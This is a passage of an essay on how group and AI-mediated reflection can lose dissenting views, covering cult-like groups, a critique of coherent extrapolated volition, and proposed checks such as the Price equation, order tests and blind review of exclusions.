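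Leverage became isolated without anyone planning it. Its researchers lived together to save money, dated each other, and got meals, therapy and transport from the organisation. When other rationalists disapproved of Leverage, its members had to defend it at parties, so they went to fewer parties. Critics who avoid or interrogate a group's members can help cut them off from criticism.

Members' ability to leave also mattered. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from groups like these, told Brennan that two people can have very different experiences of the same group, and that a major reason is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Many members were ill, unemployed or estranged from their families, so they had little of the bargaining power that Hirschman thought complaints needed to be effective.

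Leverage is harder to explain by dissenters leaving, because it disliked dismissing people and instead moved them between research groups, including some who were harming others. Brennan thinks some of them should have gone. The research groups also kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not correct the rest. Keeping people in an organisation does little good if those who disagree with them cannot see what they are doing.

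Brennan relies on interviews with ten people who belonged to these groups or were close to them. Brennan belongs to the community, and the interviewees included former partners and other acquaintances. These ties brought unusual access and candour, but someone with different friends might have heard different stories. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of their internal life speculative. Nobody recorded members' opinions over time, so the article cannot show how much any group changed because people left.

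It also cannot show that such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One interviewee suspected that they are only more interesting to read about. But even a few cases show that an interest in careful reasoning does not reliably protect a group. Most interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves caused much of the harm, because members took their conclusions seriously enough to act on them.

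Some of the groups Brennan describes went well. Members of Benton House, a shared house for young rationalists, learned to drive and got programming jobs. Within Leverage, too, groups with practical goals tended to do better than those that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's minds. Brennan attributes this to practical work showing people when they are wrong. This is worrying for reflection on values, which has few such tests and can easily turn into a long conversation about what everyone really wants.

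### Groups that did not go wrong

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Suppose 500 protest groups shrink and two of them take up arms. Someone who studied only those two would find that both had shrunk first, but only 0.4 per cent of the shrinking groups would have become violent. The others might have closed quietly or carried on with fewer members.

A similar problem affects research on failed prophecies. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive them, because surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones. One influential review gave five examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of those groups fell apart immediately, another lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth. Dissenters leaving can make a group more extreme only if enough people stay for the group to continue.

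Strictness need not lead to extremism either, and a group can make strict demands on how people live while leaving room for disagreement about what to do. The Amish have strict rules about dress and technology and refuse to use violence. The Rule of Saint Benedict, which has governed monasteries since the sixth century, requires obedience but also requires the abbot to consult all the monks on important matters, on the grounds that God often reveals the better course to the youngest.

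Moderate groups also have advantages, because a group that keeps raising its demands will at some point lose people it needs. Marginal Revolution's *A theory of liberal churches* (2011) describes a model in which simulated people repeatedly decide which groups to join. Groups that made moderate demands could succeed and sometimes dominated the population. Their demands discouraged free-riding but still let in many kinds of people, who benefited from each other's different strengths. Iannaccone himself proposed an optimal level of strictness, and Ferguson's *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth* (2014) tests this idea with survey data.

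Some departures also don't harm a group's reasoning. The campaigner at 2 may have moved to another city, realized she never cared about the zoo, or been expelled for stealing the funds. Yudkowsky advises groups to be slow to expel anyone, but he also thinks an online discussion has to exclude some people before it can start. He cites Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists make real progress only once they stop explaining themselves to outsiders.

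Even when a dissenter leaves because she disagrees, the others may already have answered her. If she thought the animals would die in the wild, and the campaign found a sanctuary for them, her objection is answered whether or not she stays. If nobody had replied to her, the campaign's new agreement counts as narrowing. The ratings are 6, 8 and 10 in both cases, so they don't distinguish the two.

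### People who cannot leave

A reflection procedure can give a simulated person less weight, even though she cannot leave it. Suppose it starts by counting the five campaigners equally. In each round, it halves the weight of anyone whose rating is more than 1.5 points below the current weighted average, because people that far from the rest are probably unreliable. The average goes from 6 to 6.75, then 7.29, then 7.62. The member at 6 is then more than 1.5 points below the average and starts to lose weight too. The average approaches 9, as it would if the members at 2, 4 and 6 had left. All five are still in the simulation, so its designers could truthfully say that nobody had been excluded.

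A procedure could also lose people by counting only those whose reflection reaches a stable result, as Freivogel did with simulated agents. That was reasonable in a study of equilibria, but doing the same with people would drop anyone who remained torn between two values, even if being torn was the right response.

In other respects the comparison with real groups is weaker. Simulated people need not depend on the procedure for housing or friends, have comrades in prison, or suffer for doubting. Designers can also record every change of weight, bring back a person whose influence had almost disappeared, and rerun the procedure with different weights, whereas the researchers who studied the Seekers could not repeat the events of December 1954 without Brother Henry.

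People who leave a real group can keep objecting. When Ayn Rand's followers split after her affair with Nathaniel Branden became known, those who sided with Branden kept arguing for a more open version of her philosophy. Former members of other groups have spoken to researchers like Lalich. A simulated person whose views get almost no weight in the procedure has no other group to join and no public to address. She also cannot threaten to leave, so she has nothing to bargain with if her objections are ignored.

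Giving someone less weight may be right if she has an independent fault, but not just because she is far from the average. In the example, the member at 6 was given less weight only because the procedure had stopped counting two other people's views.

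## Where a proposal for extrapolating humanity's values could lose dissent

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for an AI to work out what humanity wants, so the rules for doing this affect how much influence a dissenter has. In Yudkowsky's summary, the AI should imagine people as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. It should look for places where the results converge and where people's wishes support each other, and it should extrapolate and interpret all this as people would wish.

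The paper is a sketch, and Yudkowsky says in it that he may scrap the idea within a year. It still shows where dissent could disappear, and he noticed several of these places himself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable it is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana is spread out.
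- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would refuse a banana if offered one, and complain if not offered one, is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need a long education, after which the result would seem obvious. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky would normally let people extrapolate each other's volitions only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and no politician should claim to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky says people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering for someone else's good.

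He thinks an AI needs different precautions, and would let it extrapolate to medium distance even against muddled opposition from people's nearer selves. Fred's protest would therefore no longer settle the matter. This need not narrow Fred's values, because a medium-distance result is one he would accept after enough education and argument. But the content of that education matters, since Nora's cult could also describe its teaching as a long education after which everything seems obvious.

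### Which of a person's desires count

Under the clause about extrapolating people as they would wish, the AI counts only the desires that a person would want it to count. It determines which desires Fred would want included before it determines what he wants overall, so it could leave out his hatred of Steve.

Nora might use the same clause to protect her group's doctrine. If she believes that doubt is a weakness, she will ask the AI to ignore her doubts, and it will remove them before anyone examines them. If it asks her after she has learned that the ghosts do not exist, she may want to keep her doubts. When Yudkowsky discusses wisdom, he suggests imagining that people know more and think faster before asking them what wisdom is. The same order would help Nora, but he does not clearly require it for this clause.

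The clause also gives some desires authority over others. In an online discussion of CEV, the commenter Larks pointed out that extrapolation changes ordinary desires to fit a person's desires about what to desire, whereas reflective equilibrium can change either kind. In reflective equilibrium, Nora's doubts could count against her belief that she should not have them. Arbital acknowledges part of the problem, noting that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the rest.

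### Growing up together

Yudkowsky wants the AI to account for how people influence each other, rather than extrapolate each person as if they had grown up alone in a padded cell. He hopes that some of this influence makes people nicer.

It can also make them agree without giving them reasons, as happened to the people who watched a spot of light in the dark. Suppose 1 per cent of people rate the importance of some cause at 10 and everyone else rates it at 0, so the average is 0.1. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average in each round, after 20 rounds the minority's rating has fallen to about 1.3, while the majority's is still below 0.1. The minority's view has nearly disappeared, even though everyone was equally willing to move.

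Leaving out social contact would not solve this, because people also learn from each other. The AI would have to simulate conversations in which people could tell a good argument from pressure. The results would depend on who met whom and, as the experiments on group polarization suggest, on how they talked.

Yudkowsky adds that extrapolated humanity may decide that some ways of spreading ideas are not worth extrapolating. He says, for example, that the AI should not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. That seems sensible, since an idea can spread just because it is catchy. But a majority might also decide that heckling, satire and strikes are not worth extrapolating, and unpopular minorities have often used these to get a hearing.

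### How much opposition counts

Coherence in CEV means that many people strongly agree and that strong disagreement does not counter their agreement. It is not a majority vote, and Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

He gives no formula, but an invented one shows how this could work. Suppose each person's preference counts according to its strength, but half as much if it is muddled. Sixty people with a muddled preference of strength 1 then have a total weight of 30. Ten opponents with a clear preference of strength 3 also have a total weight of 30, which is enough to block the sixty. If the opponents' preference becomes muddled, their weight falls to 15 and they can no longer block the sixty.

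The discount is reasonable because nobody can satisfy a person who will complain whatever happens. But people can also be muddled because they have noticed that both sides have a point. Otto is perfectly clear about his animal shows, so his support would count in full. A neighbour who hates the shows but half believes that owners may do as they like with their animals would count for less. Yudkowsky also gives more weight to wishes that rest on a more settled philosophy, which again favours Otto over someone who is still thinking.

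Yudkowsky lists four reasons why disagreements may disappear under extrapolation. People may have guessed differently about the facts or found poor solutions to problems. They may also have impulses that would matter less if they were the people they wished to be, or have made decisions they would not want the AI to count. Correcting a fact or finding a better solution answers a disagreement, but discounting an impulse or decision removes the disagreement without answering it, which is fair only if the person has good grounds for wanting that impulse or decision discounted.

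He also hopes that hatreds will cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. But hatred often comes with a grievance, such as a lost home, which the AI would still have to address after cancelling out the hostility.

### Trying again until people agree

If people's extrapolated wishes disagree, Yudkowsky accepts that humanity does not want anything in this sense. He says the AI must not force agreement, but he would let it try a few other reasonable definitions of what people want, for example by extrapolating farther or asking its questions in a different order.

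Trying different settings could find agreement that a poor first definition had hidden, or agreement that depends on an odd choice of settings. Suppose there are ten possible distances and two orders, and each of the twenty combinations has a 5 per cent chance of producing agreement by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one combination does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In practice, similar settings would tend to give similar results, so the risk would probably be lower.

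For this reason, Yudkowsky says the search must cover few options and stop at a good enough answer, and a person must check that the answer makes sense. Arbital similarly warns that if a project team redefined CEV a dozen times, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

### The protections, and why some of them moved

Yudkowsky also wanted opposition to be easier to create than agreement. His proposal requires less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about, and it lets warnings come from more distant future selves than positive goals can. Suppose our far-off descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake.

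Yudkowsky says the AI should leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. He also rejects giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement".

In section 3.3 of the same paper, however, he moves the rules on coherence and influence out of the starting procedure. He had realised that he was describing both a pleasant way to live and a way to ask people how they want to live, and that the starting procedure should do only the second. Its main task is to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a constitution, another AI or something else.

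Rules that favour opposition could prevent that replacement. If the programmers made a bad choice at the start, people would need near-unanimity to correct it. Removing the need to compromise would also be difficult, because that would itself require a compromise. Yudkowsky therefore wants a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite everything, and he would allow the rules in the starting procedure only if they do not interfere with such a rewrite.

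That argument is serious, because a veto protects mistaken views as well as minorities. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

But the change gives dissenters the least protection during the first rewrite, when they need it most because that rewrite determines what protection they will have afterwards. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that, if 80 per cent of humanity formed one selfish bloc, they would disenfranchise the other 20 per cent or make sure that the 20 per cent also grew up selfish. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own views on everyone. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

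Some protections do not depend on the rules he moved. His explanation of the convergence clause includes leaving options open, and he later repeats that the AI must not force an answer. The rules he moved also included the discount for muddled opposition, so the change removes one way dissent could be lost as well as several protections for it.

He also considers a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project, but could not change the outcome. This could prevent a disaster, but a judge who saw only the outcome might not know whether the 20 per cent had been persuaded or excluded.

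### The later version

Arbital lists three ways the AI should idealise people: give them its knowledge, let them consider all the arguments, and give them more self-knowledge and self-control. The list does not include growing up together, so it relies less on simulated social interaction to produce agreement.

A minority might protect itself by concentrating its influence. In Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, each view has a limited amount of influence and can use it on the questions it cares about most. If 95 people spread their influence evenly over 100 questions and five people put all of theirs into one, the five have about five times as much influence on that question. According to Arbital, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals would probably prevail in this way, as long as few other people care much about being cruel.

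A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom's original version assumes that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the others' ideal world is good. If the others agree about that ideal, what they can expect from the lottery is

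0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that negotiations should not start from such a lottery. A rule that gives influence to determined minorities must therefore distinguish those trying to prevent harm from those threatening it.

Arbital's proposal for handling a selfish majority openly leaves out some people's values. After the AI has extrapolated everyone, it extrapolates the project's contributors and lets them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's reasoning that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. The contributors then vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

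The defence of the filter is that people who think it acceptable to impose their will on others cannot complain when others do it to them. Excluding people on this ground is better than excluding them merely for reaching the wrong conclusion, because it applies their own principle to them. But the AI uses the filter only if the contributors dislike the first result, and the contributors do not have to pass the filter before they vote.

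In Arbital's proposal, the AI also deletes any worry that extrapolated people have about the contributors' check, so that fear of a veto does not influence the result. If the AI interprets "worry" broadly, it might also delete a sincere belief that the contributors have no right to a veto.

### Does extrapolating farther bring people together?

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that agreement becomes harder the farther the AI extrapolates. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours similarly, but they vote differently, and if each could redesign the universe, the others might find the result unbearable. Being "more the people we wished we were" gives more weight to these ideals, on which people differ most.

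Armstrong suggests finding what humanity agrees on now and extrapolating only that. This would make agreement easier, but it would leave out everything people now dispute. In a society where half the people approved of slavery, an AI using this method would start without the other half's objection to it.

One commenter parodied a more confident answer, in which people who disagree with the speaker's ideology grew up in deprived homes, have not understood the mathematics or suffer from illusions, and once their values are extrapolated "they'll of course get over those things". This answer would get agreement by definition, as the winery did with its tasters.

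In a more substantial reply, a commenter writing as if they had designed CEV argues that the AI would work out what a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same consequences as the AI does, rather than tell him that God does not exist and then simulate him shouting at it. Grand ideals would then matter mainly where they applied to concrete situations. This approach could reduce disagreement by correcting mistaken expectations, but it might also discount principles that people hold sincerely. A pacifist's principle, for example, matters most when he feels an urge to hit back. The commenter is unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

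Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) supports Armstrong's doubts by comparing reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If each step goes in a random direction, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps would leave them about ten times as far apart.

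Facts and good arguments could lead different people toward the same values, as supporters of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) hope. Forethought replies that people who agree on every fact may still differ about which experiences are best, or how far reflection should take them from their present views. Some may want to reflect without ever questioning their religion. An AI that extrapolates people's values in the way they wish would then have a reason to leave out arguments against that religion.

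### Seven steps that each self approves

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines a chain of future selves. The first wants to be more altruistic. The second values all humans equally and cares more about animals, the third extends equal concern to every sentient creature, and the fourth to every living thing. The fifth cannot draw a sharp line between living and non-living things, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth sees art in everything, so he values everything. The seventh notices that animals destroy each other and valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all life to protect the objects that remain.

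Each self approves of becoming the next, but the first rejects the seventh. Small changes can add up this way even if each seems harmless. If each self kept 90 per cent of the previous self's values, and changes were never reversed, the seventh would keep only about 53 per cent of the first self's values.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments with an imaginary conversation in which he shows an AI the chain as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. The commenter cousin_it added an exchange in which the human asks the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI asks for a rule about which improvements are safe.

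Others thought the chain contained ordinary mistakes. The commenter moridinamael argued that "value all worthwhile things" is circular and that a cleverer Armstrong should notice this. Moridinamael also proposed keeping the first Armstrong, since nobody has to delete him, and letting him judge each new self's case before the next step. He could then still object, whereas in the original chain each new self takes over.

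Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate when the conflict is large. Lukas Gloor compared this to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man correctly sees where the reasoning leads but is wrong to treat this as an objection. Another commenter, nigerweiss, added that if people can veto any future self they now dislike, committed racists will stay racist. Nigerweiss suggested limiting the extrapolation to two or three steps at first, then letting the extrapolated person change the limit.

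A limit on steps reduces the risk but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Carinthium's better idea was to simulate an argument between the first self and the last, in which neither could use methods that the other, knowing all the facts, would consider manipulative. The seventh Armstrong would then have to answer the first one's objections to destroying all life. As Viliam_Bur objected, the two might not accept the same rules of argument. But if they could not agree on rules, that would be a reason not to report that the first self had been persuaded.

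### A reflection by real people

CEV would leave the reflection to an AI. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed that humanity do the reflecting itself, in what they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then takes its time to work out what is valuable, and only then makes bold, irreversible changes such as redesigning human biology. Ord suggested centuries or more for the reflection, and MacAskill mentioned perhaps a million years.

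The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), objects that irreversible change can come from many small choices as well as from a few momentous decisions. Within decades, these choices can add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war does. Hanson thinks such coordination should be called world government.

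People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. Requiring a strong consensus to end the reflection would be meant to protect dissenters, but it could let a small group keep everyone else reflecting forever, which is close to the inertia that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Felix Stocker made a related objection in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). In a passage that Hanson quotes, he says it would take authoritarian institutions to stop people acting in their own interests.

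Ord does not want a uniform world under a single authority. He guesses that safety would need only minimal binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. These rules would not stop the gradual changes that worry Hanson. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another replied that if cost does not matter, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. Others said that most of human history was fairly static, and that the alternatives to a long reflection might be worse.

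Hanson's objection is strongest against a reflection that tries to prevent change in the rest of society. People who wanted to settle other planets or alter their bodies would have to wait, perhaps for their whole lives. Later generations might agree that waiting was right because they had grown up with it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

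MacAskill has since widened the proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues for aiming at a society well placed to reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is now only one way to do this. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he says the reflection might not take very long with help from superintelligent AI.

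Another option he mentions is Robert Nozick's idea of many communities that people can freely leave and that cannot impose their ideals on each other. Dissenters would have somewhere to go, and nobody would need to keep the whole world from changing. But each community could become more uniform as dissenters left, and a child like Guinevere Turner would not know there was anywhere else to go.

### What is in the text and what is left to the designers

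Some of the ways CEV could lose dissent are written into the proposal, so a team could follow it perfectly and still lose dissent. The AI has to ignore desires that people do not want counted, even if a closed group taught them not to want those desires. A large majority can rewrite the procedure without the consent of the rest. In Arbital's version, the AI may also delete parts of people's reasoning. Preventing these losses would require changing the proposal.

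The proposal could also lose dissent in ways that depend on how designers carry it out. It asks what people would want if they "knew more," but seed, a commenter on Armstrong's post, pointed out that a human brain cannot hold all knowledge. The AI would have to choose what to tell people and in what order. A hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories of cruelty might have the opposite effect.

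Designers also have to decide how much detail about individual minds to include. Yudkowsky suggests that many details may not matter, because they only add unpredictability or do not agree enough with the rest of humanity. If designers leave out such details to save effort, unusual views may be among the first things they omit. Yudkowsky also worries that simulating people without making the simulations conscious could introduce systematic biases.

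People outside the project would find it hard to notice such losses. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He warns that someone who argues against her own extrapolated volition may be inventing reasons to reject a good answer. He also says that the extrapolation may be wrong, that it has no moral authority, and that nobody has to change her mind to match it. But someone who cannot see the reasoning cannot find out whether the AI answered her objection or left it out.

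## Tests that tell learning from narrowing

Even if the designers of a reflection procedure show everyone how it works, people need to know what to look for. They could run several checks on either a simulation or a series of meetings, although only a simulation can restart from exactly the same point. Some of the checks come from existing work, in which researchers change the order of arguments, hide results from the people analysing them (blinding), and count the states in which a process can end. Recording which considerations were removed and putting them back are new proposals, as is using blinding or the Price equation from evolutionary biology to check a reflection procedure.

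### Where a gain in agreement came from

Suppose 60 of 100 people accept a moral principle. The organisers exclude 30 of the 40 dissenters as confused, and the supporters persuade 5 of the remaining 10. Now 65 of 70 people accept the principle, so agreement has risen from 60 to 92.9 per cent.

The Price equation splits this rise into two parts. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, devised it to describe how the average of a trait changes from parents to offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it also applies outside biology, as long as we can link the members of the later group to members of the earlier one. In words:

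Change in the average = effect of who still counts + effect of changes in those who still count

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in symbols, which amount to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a person's view at the start, 1 if she accepts the principle and 0 if she doesn't, and Δz is the change in her view. Her weight w is 1 if she stays and 0 if the organisers exclude her. E and a bar both mean the average over all 100 people, so w̄ is 0.7. The covariance Cov(w, z) is E(wz) − w̄z̄, which is positive if supporters are more likely to stay than dissenters.

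- Exclusion: (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.60) ÷ 0.70 = 0.257, or 25.7 points.
- Persuasion: 0.05 ÷ 0.70 = 0.071, or 7.1 points.

More than three-quarters of the gain came from exclusion, which points to narrowing. The five people who changed their minds add 7.1 points because they are now counted among 70 people instead of 100. As *The generalized Price equation* (2020) explains, the second part uses the frequencies in the altered population.

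Frank also gives a version that averages the change in views over everyone, including people who no longer count:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

Here z′ is a person's final view. To use this version, we need to know what the 30 excluded people would have ended up thinking. The designers of a simulation could find out by letting those people continue in a separate run.

| If the 30 had stayed | Agreement with everyone included | Due to exclusion | Due to persuasion |
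|---|---|---|---|
| None would have changed their minds | 65% | 27.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Half would have | 80% | 12.9 points | 20.0 points |
| All would have | 95% | −2.1 points | 35.0 points |

Actual agreement is 92.9 per cent in every row. In the last row, the organisers gained nothing by excluding people, since everyone they excluded would have come to agree. Frank thinks each version suits different problems. The second seems better for detecting narrowing when we know what would have happened if everyone had stayed, because it compares the result with that outcome. With real people, we would usually have to guess what that outcome would have been.

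### What the split can hide

A large exclusion term does not prove that the organisers did anything wrong, since the 30 people may really have been confused. The persuasion term can also be large without anyone having learned anything, because, as Frank explains, it covers every change other than selection. It would still be 7.1 if the supporters had bribed the five people.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows that an overall trend can reveal little about its cause. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations in three ways. In one, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the last, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. The three trends look almost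 identical. Moral views could become simpler in the same way if people remember a rule and forget its exceptions. The equation would count this as people changing their views, even though nobody had heard a reason to change them.

The result also depends on whether we count groups or individuals. Suppose a procedure takes the average view of each of ten towns, and one town's average rises from 60 to 86 per cent because it has expelled dissenters. No town has left, so under the equation the whole change counts as a town changing its view. Frank describes how to apply the equation again within each group, which would reveal the expulsions. The equation also works with fractional weights. When the procedure described earlier reduced the influence of campaigners with low ratings, the average rose from 6 towards 9. The whole rise belongs to the first part, because no campaigner's rating changed.

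Accounting for new members requires a third term, which Frank takes from work by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith. If the organisers recruit 30 more people who already accept the principle, agreement reaches 95 per cent. Of the 35 points gained, 18 come from exclusion, 5 from persuasion and 12 from recruitment.

Sociologists make a similar distinction when they study public opinion, which can change because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) examined answers to 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They first predicted answers from year of birth alone, then used a second model that let each generation's average view change over time. If the second model was hardly better, they inferred that replacement explained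 most of the change.

Replacement mattered more for topics that people find hard to discuss. The surveys did not follow the same individuals, so this is indirect evidence about who changed their minds. But people reflecting on a sensitive question over several generations could reach agreement in this way without anyone having answered the older view.

### A record of what went missing

The Price equation can show how much exclusion contributed, but not whether there was a good reason for it. To judge that, the organisers need to record every removed input, who or what removed it, and why. The record should include arguments they refused to hear and people whose weight they reduced.

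They can then report the share of inputs they retained. This resembles faithfulness in the model of reflective equilibrium, but it also covers considerations that came up along the way. In the example, the organisers kept 70 per cent of the people overall, but reporting each side separately shows that they kept all 60 supporters and only 10 of the 40 dissenters. Of the 35 dissenting views that disappeared, the supporters can have answered at most five, because the other 30 belonged to dissenters who were not kept.

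Keeping only a low share of the considerations on one side points to narrowing, especially if the only recorded reason for dropping a view is that it did not fit or that its holder was confused. But the share depends on how people count. Someone could present one objection to animal shows as fifty, or combine fifty into one. A high share can also mislead, because a procedure could keep 99 of 100 considerations and lose the only one that mattered.

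The recorded reasons may be wrong too. Fred would have written that he wanted to kill Steve to protect people, when his real motive was hatred. The record also leaves out any argument that nobody brought up. Hana, Joel and Petra's record of their zoo discussion would show no arguments removed, although they had never heard four of the arguments against closing it.

### Putting considerations back

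After a procedure reaches a result, its designers could put back each consideration it removed and check whether the result changes. Someone who finds the consideration convincing should argue for it, because an opponent may leave out its best points. If the result changes, or stays the same only because the procedure removes the consideration again without answering it, that suggests narrowing.

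The test should require a reply that addresses the dropped consideration and that other people can examine. Running the same rules again is not enough. If the agent who lost s7 gets it back at the end, she will drop it again, because her score is still higher without it. Her final view is stable, but she has no better answer to s7 than before.

Testing considerations one at a time can also give false reassurance. Suppose the zoo campaigners will act only if they are at least 80 per cent sure. Hearing any one of the four missing arguments would leave them 89 per cent sure, but hearing all four would bring them down to 50 per cent. The designers should therefore also restore removed considerations in groups.

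The test can make a good result look bad if the person arguing for the removed view is a gifted speaker, or if people tend to agree with whoever spoke last. Letting a defender of the result reply and varying who speaks last can help prevent this.

The closest existing idea is a debate between a person's first and last selves, which Carinthium proposed in the comments on Armstrong's chain of seven selves. Another commenter, khafra, suggested preventing manipulation by letting the two selves exchange only written if-then statements with probabilities attached. Khafra was not sure this would rule out brainwashing or persuade many racists. This rule would also exclude anyone who could describe a wrong vividly but could not yet state a principle against it.

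### Changing the order and the starting group

The woman who rejected the ideas about the baby and the dog might have rejected her principle instead if she had considered those ideas first. Designers can test for effects like this by repeating a procedure with the same arguments in a different order and comparing both the results and the records of what was removed. If whatever comes late tends to be removed, its removal is poor evidence that anything was wrong with it.

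Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, did something similar with language models. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those that had divided readers most. Two or three models then spent up to four rounds debating who was to blame. In some debates they answered at the same time, and in others they took turns and could see the answers already given.

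Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 did. The models and the disputes were the same, so most of the early agreement when Claude went first depended on the order.

When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude. But when they took turns, each earlier vote for a verdict in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by about nine. When all three models took turns, they agreed on virtually every dispute.

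When models in the simultaneous debates moved from disagreement to agreement, the values they appealed to also became more similar. Someone who read only their final explanations might have concluded that they had found common reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, on models that are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Their results still show why designers should test a procedure in more than one order.

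A procedure can pass this test without reasoning well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. They had the model compare its own arguments in pairs, rewarded the arguments it preferred, and then tested it on new cases.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on ambiguous dilemmas changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
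| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was much less sensitive to order, but no better at moral judgment by these measures. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples reduced the effect of order further, to 2.1 per cent, but made it accept the user's framing 29 per cent of the time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and trained each version once. Even so, a designer who tested only for order effects would have counted both the training and the examples as improvements.

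Changing the starting group can reveal problems that reordering does not. The designers could begin with a different mixture of people, or with people who grew up elsewhere, and see whether the procedure reaches the same result. If it doesn't, the original group may have left something out, but the groups may also have had different needs or faced a question with two equally good answers. If every group reaches the same result, they may still all have made the same mistake.

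### Judging exclusions blind

The organisers excluded 30 dissenters and no supporters for being confused. They may have been stricter with people who disagreed with them, perhaps without meaning to. Physicists and psychologists can limit this kind of bias through blind analysis. A computer hides the real results by adding noise, shifting the figures or scrambling the labels, so that researchers decide how to analyse the data before they know which conclusion their decisions will favour (Stanford News, 2015).

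*Flexible Yet Fair* recommends the method for psychology and explains that it needs at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to plan the analysis. In a reflection procedure, a clerk could remove the conclusion from each person's reasoning before a judge decides whether the reasoning is confused. For example, "It must be right because my grandmother said so" is equally weak whatever the grandmother said. If the reasoning gives the conclusion away, the clerk could write a matching version for the other side.

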